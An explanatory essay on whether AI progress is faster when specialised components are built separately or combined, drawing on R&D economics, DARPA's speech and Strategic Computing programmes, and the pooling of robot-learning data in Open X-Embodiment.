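# Centralised integration versus distributed development of specialised AI components

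## What is being centralised, and why it might speed or slow progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can be developed in two broad ways. Separate groups can each build a specialised component that does one kind of task well, such as recognising speech or predicting the structure of proteins. Or one group can try to combine many abilities in a single general-purpose system, which handles different kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. The large language models of the 2020s are the obvious examples of general-purpose systems. Several of the companies that make them are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do, though definitions differ.

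If developing specialised AI components separately slows progress toward general-purpose systems, pooling the work in one model, one company or one public project might speed things up, at the risk of putting a great deal of power in few hands. "Centralisation" covers at least three different things here, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

### Three things that people call centralisation

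Technical integration means combining capabilities in one system. Developers can do this by training on several tasks together, by merging trained models, or by agreeing on an interface, which is the form in which one component passes information to another. On one hypothesis, called patchwork AGI, general capability would first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which is generally capable alone. Organisational centralisation means placing people, money and computing power under one management. Central control means that one body has the power to decide what gets built, who may use it and for what purpose.

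These forms of centralisation often occur together, but each also occurs alone. The Model Context Protocol, for example, is an interface that connects AI applications to outside tools and data. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave it to a fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. By then, according to the blog of the Model Context Protocol (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Anthropic's own Claude all supported it. The makers of these rival products share an interface but not management, and none of them decides what the others may build.

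Shared computing centres come close to organisational centralisation alone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran their experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* on machines from two such centres, MIT SuperCloud and the Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center. These centres run hardware for many research groups but do not merge the groups' models or tell them which ones to train.

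Control can be centralised without merging the developers or combining their work. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes how American military authorities backed rival full-scale prototypes during the development of the F-22 and F-35. The competing firms stayed separate and nobody combined their aircraft, but one buyer decided which design went ahead.

A finding that jointly trained models perform better is not by itself a reason to want one company or government in charge of them.

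### Why separate development might slow progress

The most familiar complaint about distributed development is that separate groups do the same work twice. Scherer illustrates the size of the problem with a simulated dartboard of 100 cells, each with a different payoff. Each throw represents a research project and lands on a random cell, and a second hit on the same cell earns nothing. Out of 100 throws, about 36 on average were repeats, so 100 uncoordinated projects covered only about 64 of the possibilities. A coordinator who could assign the targets would cover all 100, but would have to know where they were, and that knowledge would remove much of the need for research.

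Real laboratories may duplicate each other's work more than they would if they chose their approaches at random. Many of the possible strategies for attacking a scientific problem are public knowledge, as Dasgupta and Maskin point out in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, so rivals can easily pick the same one. Some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the odds that somebody succeeds. The probability model in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* accounts for that benefit and still suggests that competing firms may duplicate too much work, partly because too many of them enter.

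Incompatible interfaces are a more mechanical problem. If each of *n* parts has to exchange information with every other, and each pair needs its own interface, the number of interfaces is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so ten parts need 45 and a hundred need 4,950. With a shared standard, each part needs only one connection, so ten parts need 10 and a hundred need 100. Adding an eleventh part takes ten new interfaces without the standard and one with it. The pairwise figures are upper limits, because many pairs of parts never have anything to exchange. But people have to agree on a standard, and any information its format can't represent is lost.

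The Model Context Protocol is a two-sided version of this, with applications on one side and data sources on the other. The 2025 announcement names six products that support it and reports 10,000 active servers. Linking each product to each server separately would take up to 60,000 connectors, whereas linking them all to the standard takes 10,006. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Model Context Protocol* page now reports 3,688 contributing organisations. Developers can therefore considerably reduce the incompatibility that comes with separate development by sharing a standard, without merging anything else.

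A shared interface does not help the components learn, though. Training on one task or data source can improve performance on another, which is called positive transfer, or worsen it, which is called negative transfer. Groups that train separately miss out on positive transfer between their tasks but also avoid negative transfer.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured positive transfer and interference between human languages. They trained a model on one language alone and noted its prediction error after 42 billion tokens (word fragments). Then they counted how many tokens a second model needed to match that error when half its training text was in another language. If it needed exactly twice as many, the other language had made no difference and the score was zero. The score was positive if the model needed fewer tokens than that, which indicated positive transfer,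 and negative if it needed more, which indicated interference. They measured 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table of languages. In the 30-language version, English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 languages, while Urdu and Pashto interfered with every language. Even pairs with a common script averaged −0.23, against −0.39 for pairs without one. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B had no significant correlation with how much B helped A.

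They also fitted a formula for how model size and training data must grow as a model covers more languages. Quadrupling the number of languages without losing quality requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much training data. Compute grows with the product of the two, so it rises about 3.84 times. Four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would need 4 times the original compute. On these figures, joint training uses only about 4% less compute, but it leaves one model to maintain instead of four.

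Other mixtures of training tasks give better results. *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions about images, using six categories of task such as reading charts, solving science problems and locating objects. Training on any single category did not reliably improve performance on the others. Science problems, for instance, led a model to backtrack more in its reasoning, while locating objects led it to backtrack less and search in a more directed way. Training on an equal mixture of all six raised the average score of one starting model by 5.8 points. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), language models trained on several domains together picked up some abilities that the single-domain models lacked.

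Combining specialisms can also help some tasks and harm others within one experiment. *Proxy OPD* (2026) used three small expert models, in mathematics, programming and instruction following, to teach a single larger one. Joint teaching improved mathematics and programming but made instruction following worse. Specialising has drawbacks too. In *KALAVAI* (2026), small models trained on one domain steadily got worse at the others. There is probably no fixed list of tasks that belong together. Earlier work on vision networks, which *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping* (2026) reviews, found that whether two tasks help each other changes with the size of the network and the amount of training data.

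Money also matters, because some experiments need more computing power than a small group can buy. The psychologist Gary Marcus makes a similar complaint about small laboratories. Gundlach and colleagues offer a reason why this matters more than it used to. They compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it displaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They estimated that the innovations they could account for between 2012 and 2023 together increased efficiency about 20-fold for a tiny training run and 3,360-fold at 2023 budgets. The larger number is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and small changes in the fitted curves would change it.

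If that is roughly right, a laboratory that can afford only small runs gets less out of each new idea. It may also miss good ideas, because an improvement that works well at scale can look unremarkable in a small test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the extreme case, in which better algorithms stop helping once there is too little compute to make use of them. These effects favour large budgets, but they favour a single organisation only where there is not enough money to fund two large organisations.

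The last reason concerns incentives. *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992 working paper; journal version 1995) studied technologies that many industries use as an input, such as the electric motor and the semiconductor. Better chips give computer makers more reason to design better computers, and better computers enlarge the market for better chips. In the paper's model, the maker of the general technology chooses its quality, *z*, and each user industry *a* chooses its own level of technology, *T*<sub>a</sub>. A higher *z* increases what a user gains from raising *T*<sub>a</sub>, and a higher *T*<sub>a</sub> gives the maker more reason to raise *z*. But each side pays the full cost of its own research and collects only part of the benefit.

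Suppose an improvement would cost the maker 10, bring it 6 in extra sales and bring its users 9. The total benefit of 15 exceeds the cost, but the maker alone would lose 4, so it does not go ahead. The users then have less reason to invest in their own products, the market stays smaller, and the next improvement looks even less profitable to the maker. Changing the price does not solve this, because any price above the cost of production discourages the users, and a price equal to it leaves the maker nothing to fund research with. The users have a similar problem among themselves. Each user's investment helps pay for a better chip, which benefits the others, but it cannot charge them for that benefit. The paper describes the result as "too little, too late" innovation on both sides.

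The analogy to AI seems fair, with a model developer as the maker and the firms that build on its models as the users. But it does not immediately follow that AI needs one big organisation, because Bresnahan and Trajtenberg discuss several other remedies. Binding contracts over technology would help, if anyone could enforce them. So would a large customer with demanding needs, as the US Defense Department was for microelectronics in the 1950s and 1960s, and as the Bell System and IBM were in their own ways. Their main result also depends on an assumption, which they call plausible but do not prove, about how the gains from better quality divide between maker and users. The model gives only the direction of the effect, so it can't be used to estimate how much progress AI is losing this way.

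### Why separate development might speed it up

Suppose five teams try different approaches to a problem, each with an independent 20% chance of success. The probability that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 67%, compared with 20% if a planner had backed only one team.

The economist Richard Nelson worked out when this kind of parallel search is worthwhile, first in a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, and then in a 1961 article. Scherer goes through the article's main example, in which the air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to test. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which would take another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, finishing it would take $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected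 cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two, these fall to $88 million and 50.8 months, because the air force is more likely to have a good design to finish. If each month of delay costs a further $1 million, three prototypes are best. Nelson concluded that one should be "wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another and stopping at the first good one. With up to three attempts in sequence, the expected cost is only $80.4 million, though developing the fighter takes 65.7 months. On this view, parallel search mostly saves time, and whether that is worth the money depends on how valuable the result is.

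The 67% also depends on the teams' chances being independent. All five might instead rely on the same underlying design, with an even chance that it is a dead end and a 40% chance of success for each team if it is sound. Each team's overall chance would still be 20%, but the chance that at least one succeeds would drop to 46%, and no number of extra teams could lift it above 50%. Correlation like this can arise inside one organisation whose managers favour a certain approach. It can just as easily arise among separate companies whose researchers read the same papers and come from the same universities, so the number of laboratories is a poor measure of the number of independent attempts.

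The conclusion can reverse if useful work requires a minimum budget. Suppose the five teams divide a fixed sum that would give a single team a 20% chance of success. Splitting the money is then better only if each small team's chance stays above about 4.4%, the point at which all five together reach 20%. If a useful experiment costs more than a fifth of the sum, no small team can run one, and their combined chance is zero.

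Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended parallel projects most clearly when the advance sought is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The search for general-purpose AI seems to meet the first two conditions. The third is doubtful, because if an idea's full value shows only in a large training run, a small test is a weak guide to which design to fund. Small tests still offer some guidance, since the Transformer was already ahead of the LSTM in small runs by Gundlach and colleagues.

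A single organisation can also pursue several approaches in parallel if its leaders are willing to keep funding those they currently rate low. In the Second World War, American authorities at first backed five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. The planners' ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. A later review, RAND's *Exploring Parallel Development in the Context of Agile Acquisition*, finds parallel development useful but not always appropriate, and identifies an honest assessment of technological risk as the most important condition for success. The head of a single large laboratory might not assess a favourite project honestly.

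Separate firms have an advantage here because nobody needs the approval of a sceptical boss who also runs every alternative. Competition also pushes firms to finish first. This pressure can be useful, since innovators usually capture only part of the social benefit of their work and would otherwise try too few approaches. But it also causes the excessive duplication described earlier, so we cannot tell from theory alone whether a given field has too much or too little rivalry.

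Local knowledge is harder to put into a model. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg note that outsiders to an industry may not know, let alone foresee, which features of a technology matter there. The first transistors went into hearing aids. Few people would have thought of mixing fuel and air in a car engine as computing until chips became cheap enough to do it. People working in an industry could find such uses by experimenting, while a central planner would have had to guess at them.

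The most general argument for separate parts comes from *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. He imagines two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if he is interrupted, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so an interruption ruins only the unit he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus finishes about 44 watches in every million attempts, while Hora completes about nine out of ten units. As a result, Tempus takes roughly 4,000 times as long per watch.

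Simon calls a system *nearly decomposable* when the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with one another. Each part behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long ones it depends only on the aggregate behaviour of the others. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each split into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out within each room in hours and across the building in days, so predicting one room's temperature does not require measuring every cubicle in the next. People can improve the parts of such a system separately. Simon (2002), in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, argues that organisms built this way gain fitness much faster under natural selection.

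Experiments are needed to find out how closely the abilities of an AI system resemble Hora's watch. A speech recogniser that passes a transcript to a translation program looks nearly decomposable, but the transcript leaves out the speaker's tone of voice, which could sometimes help the translation. Training for one ability can also improve or impair another. Where this transfer between tasks is strong, teams that work separately will miss gains or create problems for whoever has to combine their work.

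### Four questions for any case

Centralisation may mean joining models, data, staff, budgets or only an interface, and success in joining one of these is weak evidence about the others.

A standard that rival firms adopt voluntarily and a programme that one director can cancel may produce similar machines, but decision-making power is much more concentrated in the programme.

Whether combining components counts as progress depends on what is measured and what the system is compared with. A combined system can beat each of its parts and still do worse than a single model trained jointly on the same budget. It can also reach the same result sooner or more cheaply without becoming more general.

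The hardest question to answer is usually what else, besides the merger, could explain the result. A merged laboratory tends to have more computing power than the groups it replaced and several more years of other people's published research to draw on. Either might have produced a better model without the merger.

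## DARPA's attempts to assemble AI from separate parts, 1971–1993

DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, twice paid for large efforts to build an intelligent system from components that different people had made. The Speech Understanding Research programme (1971–76) ended in a fairly direct contest between a modular design and an integrated one. In the far more ambitious Strategic Computing Initiative (1983–93), one office tried to advance chips, computers and several branches of AI together, and to join the results into working military systems.

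### The speech programme

In 1971, a study committee set the speech programme's target for 1976. A system should understand connected speech, in which people do not pause between words, from many speakers and with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, and get the meaning wrong in fewer than 10% of sentences. The committee allowed a quiet room, a good microphone, an artificial grammar and a narrow subject. Even so, the target was a big step up from Hearsay-I, an early Carnegie Mellon University system with a vocabulary of fewer than 100 words, according to Erman and Lesser in *The Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System*.

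DARPA paid several groups to pursue the target separately. The engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) built HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean". The research institute SRI and the System Development Corporation (SDC) built one system each, and Carnegie Mellon built two, Hearsay-II and Harpy. All of them had to combine several kinds of knowledge, because sound alone is too ambiguous. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) gives the example of a listener who can't tell "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings", which leaves four possible phrases, from "till Bob rings" to "tell Bob brings". The listener needs grammar and context to narrow them down.

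### How Hearsay-II worked

Hearsay-II kept each kind of knowledge in a separate program, called a knowledge source. One dealt with syllables, another with grammar, and so on. These programs communicated only by reading and writing hypotheses on a shared data structure, the blackboard, which had levels for sound segments, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. Each hypothesis had a start time, an end time and a credibility rating.

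A knowledge source consisted of a condition and an action. When something on the blackboard met the condition, the action joined a queue, and a scheduler ran whichever waiting action looked most useful. The blackboard was a shared interface, so the components did not need separate connections to each other. Some modern teams of AI agents resemble this design.

Hearsay-II and Harpy both answered questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. Erman and colleagues trace how Hearsay-II processed one 2.25-second spoken question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" It first cut the sound into segments and scored each against 98 templates of speech sounds. Other knowledge sources then grouped the segments into likely syllables and looked up words that contained them. This produced 90 word hypotheses, which included "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman" but missed "any" and "Feigenbaum".

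The next knowledge source joined neighbouring words into short sequences. The best were "are" at the start of the sentence, rated 97 out of 100, and "and Feldman" at the end, rated 90. It also produced two wrong sequences, "eight" and "Shaw and Marvin". The system then tried to extend the good sequences. The grammar allowed 292 words after "are", but 277 of them did not match the sound. Among the remaining 15, a wrong word, "Reddy", scored 85, while the right one, "any", scored only 65.

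A system working strictly from left to right might have gone wrong here, but the scheduler moved to the end of the sentence, where "Feigenbaum" was the best match for the gap before "and Feldman". The system added "by" before that, then "any". It already had "are any" from the start of the sentence, so it could join the two fragments into a complete sentence. It explored a few alternatives, such as "are Reddy cited by", found none better and turned the completed sentence into a database query.

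### How Harpy worked

Harpy's designers combined its knowledge of grammar and pronunciation into a single network before the system processed any speech. A compiler program turned the grammar into a network of words, in which every permitted sentence was a path from a start node to an end node. It then replaced each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations and applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. For the 1,011-word task, the resulting network had 15,000 nodes, each standing for a speech sound, and took 13 hours of computer time to compile.

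To recognise a sentence, Harpy matched the segments against this network one at a time, from left to right. It kept a running score for each path and, after every segment, dropped the paths that had fallen too far behind the best one, a method called beam search. If the best path has 60 points and the permitted gap is 10, the search drops any path below 50. When many paths have similar scores, the search keeps them all and slows down. Harpy typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes.

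Given the question about Feigenbaum and Feldman, Harpy would start down the paths for "are Reddy" and "are any" together. Although "Reddy" matched the sounds better, Harpy would keep the "are any" path as long as its score stayed within the permitted gap. The sounds of "by Feigenbaum and Feldman" would then raise that path's score relative to the other, and Harpy would choose the best complete path as its answer. Harpy needed no scheduler and no messages between programs.

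Each design had elements of the other. Harpy took its segments from the same separate program as Hearsay-II, and Hearsay-II checked each candidate word with what was in effect a miniature Harpy, with one network per word.

### What the scores show

Erman and colleagues reproduce a comparison of the systems at the programme's official end in September 1976. The branching factor in the table measures how many words the grammar allowed next, on average, so a higher number means a harder task. Computation is given in millions of instructions per second of speech, and the programme's target was about 300.

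| System | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Speakers | Test sentences | Errors of meaning | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 1,011 | 33 | 5 | 184 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 1,011 | 33 and 46 | 1 | 22 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 1,097 | 196 | 3 | 124 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 1,000 | 105 | 1 | 54 | 76% | 92 |

Only Harpy clearly met the target. HWIM and the SDC system worked with much looser grammars, so their scores are weak evidence that their designs were worse. Harpy and Hearsay-II are easier to compare because they shared a task, and Harpy made fewer errors with a third of the computing. The difference in accuracy is less certain than the difference in computing, because Hearsay-II's 9% error rate came from two errors in 22 sentences, and one more would have made it 14%. By the end of 1976 an improved Hearsay-II still had 9% errors of meaning, on 23 new sentences,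 but had reduced its computing figure to 60.

Erman and colleagues give three reasons for Harpy's accuracy, and only the first concerns integration. Searching the compiled network took so little computation that Harpy could keep doubtful paths under consideration for longer, which made it less likely to discard the right one. Harpy also had better rules for the joins between words, which Hearsay-II could have used too. Finally, its developers had tested and tuned it far more, partly because each test run took little computation. Harpy is therefore good evidence that one integrated representation is more efficient on a narrow task, but weaker evidence that it is more accurate.

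Harpy's approach suits broad tasks less well. It worked because its designers could list every permitted sentence in a network small enough to fit in a computer. The network grows very large as the language becomes more complex, and any new kind of knowledge has to be added as extra nodes and paths. That is easy to do with pronunciation rules, but probably not with knowledge of what the speaker is trying to find out.

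The modular design also made the system easier to revise. The first complete version of Hearsay-II, in January 1976, got more than 90% of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words. By September the team had substantially rearranged its knowledge sources and reached the scores in the table. Erman and colleagues, who designed the framework and so are not neutral, believe that building each version from scratch would have cost more.

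The team also found that flexible scheduling helped only when the components' own ratings were fairly reliable. In one test, letting the scheduler choose the most promising action gave a 29% error rate, against 48% when the system ran every available action in turn, and took less than half the computing time. But flexible scheduling harmed performance at the lower levels, where the ratings were poor. The first pass found only about 75% of the words in a sentence, and it typically ranked a correct word fourth or fifth among some 20 wrong ones. The team went back to a fixed order for those levels.

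Harpy's integrated design owed a good deal to separate development. According to *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Harpy grew out of a systematic comparison of two earlier, rival Carnegie Mellon systems, Hearsay-I and Dragon. Dragon stored its knowledge as a network and searched all of it. Baker (1975), in *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition*, reported that Dragon got 49% of utterances right. Harpy kept the network but searched only the best few paths.

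### The plan for Strategic Computing

DARPA withdrew its support for speech recognition in 1976 because progress seemed inadequate, Harpy notwithstanding. The money returned in 1983 as part of something much larger. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the published plan, set out a pyramid of technologies in which each layer would support the one above:

- infrastructure, such as networks, design tools and services for making experimental chips
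- microelectronics, in silicon and gallium arsenide
- computer architectures, especially machines with many processors working in parallel
- "intelligent functions", namely vision, speech, natural language and expert systems, which apply rules gathered from human specialists
- military applications

DARPA estimated that the programme's first five years would cost about $600 million. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of the programme, puts the final cost at just over $1 billion. DARPA commissioned that history but later stopped funding it and never gave the historians full access to its records, so it is independent but has gaps.

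The planners linked the timetables, so that an application would need a certain level of vision or speech by a certain date, which in turn would need a computer of a certain speed. They intended demanding applications to "pull" the research along. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, favoured this approach because Congress and the armed services wanted to know what they were buying. Robert Kahn, who had conceived the programme, thought research was too unpredictable to plan this way. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* says he considered naming specific applications something of a fool's errand. The final plan contained both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timetable, and nobody ever reconciled them.

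DARPA planned three applications, one for each of the main armed services. The army's Autonomous Land Vehicle would plan a route, drive it and steer around obstacles that its sensors found. It had to recognise roads, trees and ditches from camera images while moving. DARPA estimated that the vision system would need a computer that could run 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, use less than a kilowatt and fit in the vehicle. The available rate in 1983 was 30 to 40 million instructions per second.

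The air force's Pilot's Associate was meant to help a pilot revise plans, assess threats and watch for faults. It needed five cooperating expert systems and a speech recogniser that could understand a pilot under stress in a noisy cockpit. The navy's battle management project consisted of a shipboard system for spotting threats to a carrier group and five expert systems at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, for tasks such as tracking which ships were ready and comparing possible campaigns.

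### Where the layers failed to connect

All three applications depended on expert systems, which were the most ambitious part of DARPA's plan. Companies at the time built each expert system by hand for one customer. DARPA wanted a reusable shell that could serve all three applications once somebody supplied the relevant rules. The plan also called for systems with 30,000 rules running at 12,000 rules per second, when existing ones had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 per second.

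DARPA gave the job to two young Californian companies. Teknowledge had mostly done consulting, and IntelliCorp was just changing from a genetic engineering software business into an AI company. Roland and Shiman note that their proposals were the best DARPA received. Each company had to combine features that researchers had built separately, such as reasoning with uncertain information, planning, and explaining how the program reached its conclusion.

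Neither Teknowledge nor IntelliCorp succeeded. Teknowledge's shell, ABE, arrived late and lacked the promised ability to make diverse components work together. It was written in the programming language LISP, but General Motors, an important investor, wanted C. DARPA had said in 1983 that it would support C, but its second contract with Teknowledge did not include money to convert ABE. At IntelliCorp, the lead researcher, Richard Fikes, left in October 1987. The remaining researchers each worked on their own piece, and according to Roland and Shiman, the pieces did not connect because no one worked on connecting them.

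The application builders made some use of both shells, but mostly had to rely on much less powerful custom software. Vision fell furthest behind. Faster computers could process the camera data, but nobody had algorithms that could interpret it with human speed and accuracy. By 1987 the planners had dropped their goal of reconnaissance in a changing environment. DARPA eventually cancelled the land vehicle, but a related Carnegie Mellon project, NavLab, continued and produced vehicles far better than any from 1983.

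Other components did well separately. By the end of the programme, speech recognisers could handle continuous speech from any speaker in moderate noise, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, ten times the 1971 target. Work on natural language also beat its milestones. The parallel computers ran real applications, though they remained very hard to program. The MOSIS service let university researchers have their chip designs made, and it continued as a public good.

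The applications had mixed results. The battle management project gave the navy two expert systems that were useful for planning and analysis. The Pilot's Associate yielded some useful parts before DARPA cancelled it. DART, a logistics program that joined the portfolio later, reportedly helped American forces so much in the 1991 Gulf War that it repaid everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. Roland and Shiman repeat this claim secondhand, without an accounting to support it.

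### Eight ways to run one programme

A plan with interlocked timetables needs someone to coordinate them, but DARPA had seven directors between 1983 and 1993, one of them acting. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, whom Cooper had hired to carry out the plan, all left within months of one another in 1985.

Ronald Ohlander, who managed the AI work, proposed the most practical way to join the parts. In each field, one contractor would collect the others' results, combine them and give the application builders a finished capability. He left before the scheme was fully developed. Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office in 1985, reorganised the projects into new categories, which broke some of the links between them, and then spent much of his time fighting budget cuts.

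Jack Schwartz, who followed in 1987, doubted that anyone could orchestrate machine intelligence. He preferred to "ride the wave", funding whatever was advancing and cutting what was not. On his first trip to the west coast, he gave the head of each project 15 minutes or less to justify its funding. He let the two expert system contracts run down and refused to extend them. That may well have been the right decision, but it removed a component that all three applications depended on. If the projects had been less dependent on each other, one sceptical official could not have done so much damage to the others, but he also could not have saved so much money.

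Central funding also affected the computer market. By 1993 two suppliers that DARPA had backed, Thinking Machines and Intel, held about two-thirds of the commercial market for massively parallel computers, and critics blamed favouritism. Congressional auditors found that DARPA had played no part in any major purchase of new machines from the two companies' rivals. The official responsible, Stephen Squires, lost his post that August, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later. By then the programme had quietly ended, and DARPA had shifted its computer research from machine intelligence to high-performance computing.

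### Were the parts too weak to connect?

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection". A rival explanation is that the components were not good enough for any amount of coordination to help. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, leans towards the rival explanation, suggesting that the bottlenecks may have been insurmountable and many of the goals premature.

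The contrast between speech and vision favours the rival explanation. DARPA funded both fields, with the same turnover of managers and much the same arrangement for combining results. Eight contractors working on continuous speech and eleven vision projects sent their work to Carnegie Mellon to be integrated. Speech exceeded its goals and vision missed them badly, so management can hardly be the main reason for the difference. Speech researchers had useful ideas from linguistics and got better results from faster computers, while vision researchers also had faster computers but still lacked a method.

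The results of the applications also fit this pattern. Battle management worked, and it relied mainly on language, speech and planning software, which were the stronger components. The land vehicle relied on vision, which was weaker, and it fared worse. But battle management's developers also had close contact with users, which may explain some of its success. At Pearl Harbor, they tested their software on the same data that was coming into the fleet's headquarters, and experienced officers told them what was wrong with it.

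The two explanations are harder to separate for expert systems. The lack of money for C and the drift at IntelliCorp after Fikes left were failures of coordination, and better managers might have avoided them. But Schwartz argued that expert systems worked by clever programming within a narrow subject, and that AI had no general principles from which to build a generic one. If he was right, better management could not have made the shell possible. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led the work at Teknowledge and earlier helped build Hearsay-II, wrote in 1993 that the current generation of such technologies had "no hope" of producing robust, general, human-like intelligence.

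The layered design also made weak components more damaging, because five layers that depend on one another must all work, whereas five teams attacking the same problem need only one success. If each layer independently had an 80% chance of being ready on time, all five would be ready only about 33% of the time. The real chances were surely lower, since Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85% of DARPA's attempts fail. Coordination can improve these odds by moving money to a layer that is falling behind, but only if a lack of money is causing the delay.

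Roland and Shiman come close to accepting this themselves. They contrast Strategic Computing with the Apollo spacecraft, which had more than seven million parts. Apollo's managers could plan how to connect them because the parts either existed or were within reach. Strategic Computing still had to invent its parts, and the historians find it hard to see how anyone could have planned the connections in advance. When Carnegie Mellon later put its NavLab III vehicle on the road, it connected the vehicle to a Sparc laptop, which had come from outside the programme.

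## Pooling robot data across laboratories

The laboratories studying robot learning in the early 2020s answered to no common body, and their work was even more fragmented than that of DARPA's contractors, who at least shared one supervising office. Each laboratory usually had its own robot, cameras and control software. It recorded its own demonstrations and trained its own model, often a new one for every task or even every room.

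Robot demonstrations were slow to record. Google needed 13 robots and 17 months to collect about 130,000 of them for its RT-1 model, according to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works. Developers of language models could take text from the web, but the web contains very few records of the commands that move a robot.

In *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), researchers from 21 institutions tested whether they could get round this problem by pooling their existing data. They combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, covering 22 types of robot and more than a million trajectories. A trajectory records one attempt at a task, with the camera images and the commands that the robot carried out. A few large datasets from two types of robot supplied most of the trajectories.

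### One format for many robots

A common file format was enough for storing the recordings, but a single model also needed inputs and outputs that looked alike. O'Neill and colleagues converted them in five steps:

1. They picked one camera view from each dataset and resized its images to a common resolution.
2. They turned each robot's commands into seven numbers that describe its hand: three for position, three for rotation and one for how far the gripper is open.
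3. They rescaled these numbers separately for each dataset.
4. They divided each scale into 256 equal bins and added an eighth scale for ending the attempt. The model then chose one bin on each scale, much as a language model chooses its next word.
5. When the model ran on a particular robot, they reversed that robot's rescaling to get a real command.

Suppose one arm's recordings contain movements of up to 5 cm forwards or backwards at each step, and another's up to 10 cm. A bin three-quarters of the way along the scale then means 2.5 cm forwards for the first arm and 5 cm for the second.

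The alignment was only rough. The datasets used different coordinate frames, so "forwards" for one arm might be "left" for another, and some recorded positions while others recorded speeds. The same seven numbers could therefore produce very different motions, and the model had to infer the appropriate kind from the images and the instruction.

Later developers have given their models more information about the robot. The model in the *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) also receives a description of the robot's joints. Two of the arms it controls, Piper and Piper-X, have the same camera arrangement and the same number of joint readings, so the size of the input does not show which arm is in use.

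### The 2023 experiments

O'Neill and colleagues trained two existing designs, RT-1 and RT-2, on the pooled data and called the results RT-1-X and RT-2-X. RT-1 is a small network made for robots, with 35 million parameters. RT-2 is a vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the web, that outputs robot commands as if they were words. The largest version of RT-2 they used had 55 billion parameters. When training began, the pool contained data from only nine of the 22 robot types, all of them arms. They tested the models in 3,600 trials on six robots.

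For each of five small datasets, the team compared RT-1-X with the method the dataset's creators had developed. RT-1-X did better on four of the five, and its average success rate was 50% higher in relative terms, as in a rise from 40% to 60%. It also did about 50% better than copies of RT-1 trained on each dataset alone. Because RT-1 and RT-1-X have the same architecture, its advantage over those copies almost certainly came from the other laboratories' data. More recordings from the laboratory's own robot might have helped even more, but small laboratories did not have them.

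When a robot already had plenty of data, the small model trained on pooled data performed worse than RT-1 trained only on that robot's data. Bridge, in the table below, is a large university dataset recorded on a WidowX robot arm.

| Test | Creators' method | RT-1, one dataset | RT-1-X, pooled | RT-2-X, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge tasks, at Stanford | 13% | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| Bridge tasks, at Berkeley | 13% | 30% | 27% | 30% |
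| Google Robot tasks | – | 92% | 73% | 91% |

O'Neill and colleagues think RT-1-X was too small to absorb so much varied data. They conclude from RT-2-X's scores that pooling can help even robots that already have a lot of data, if the model is large enough. The table only weakly supports this, because RT-2-X was more than 1,500 times the size of RT-1 and was also trained on web data, and the table includes no RT-2 trained on a single robot's data for comparison. On the Google Robot, RT-2-X only matched the much smaller specialist.

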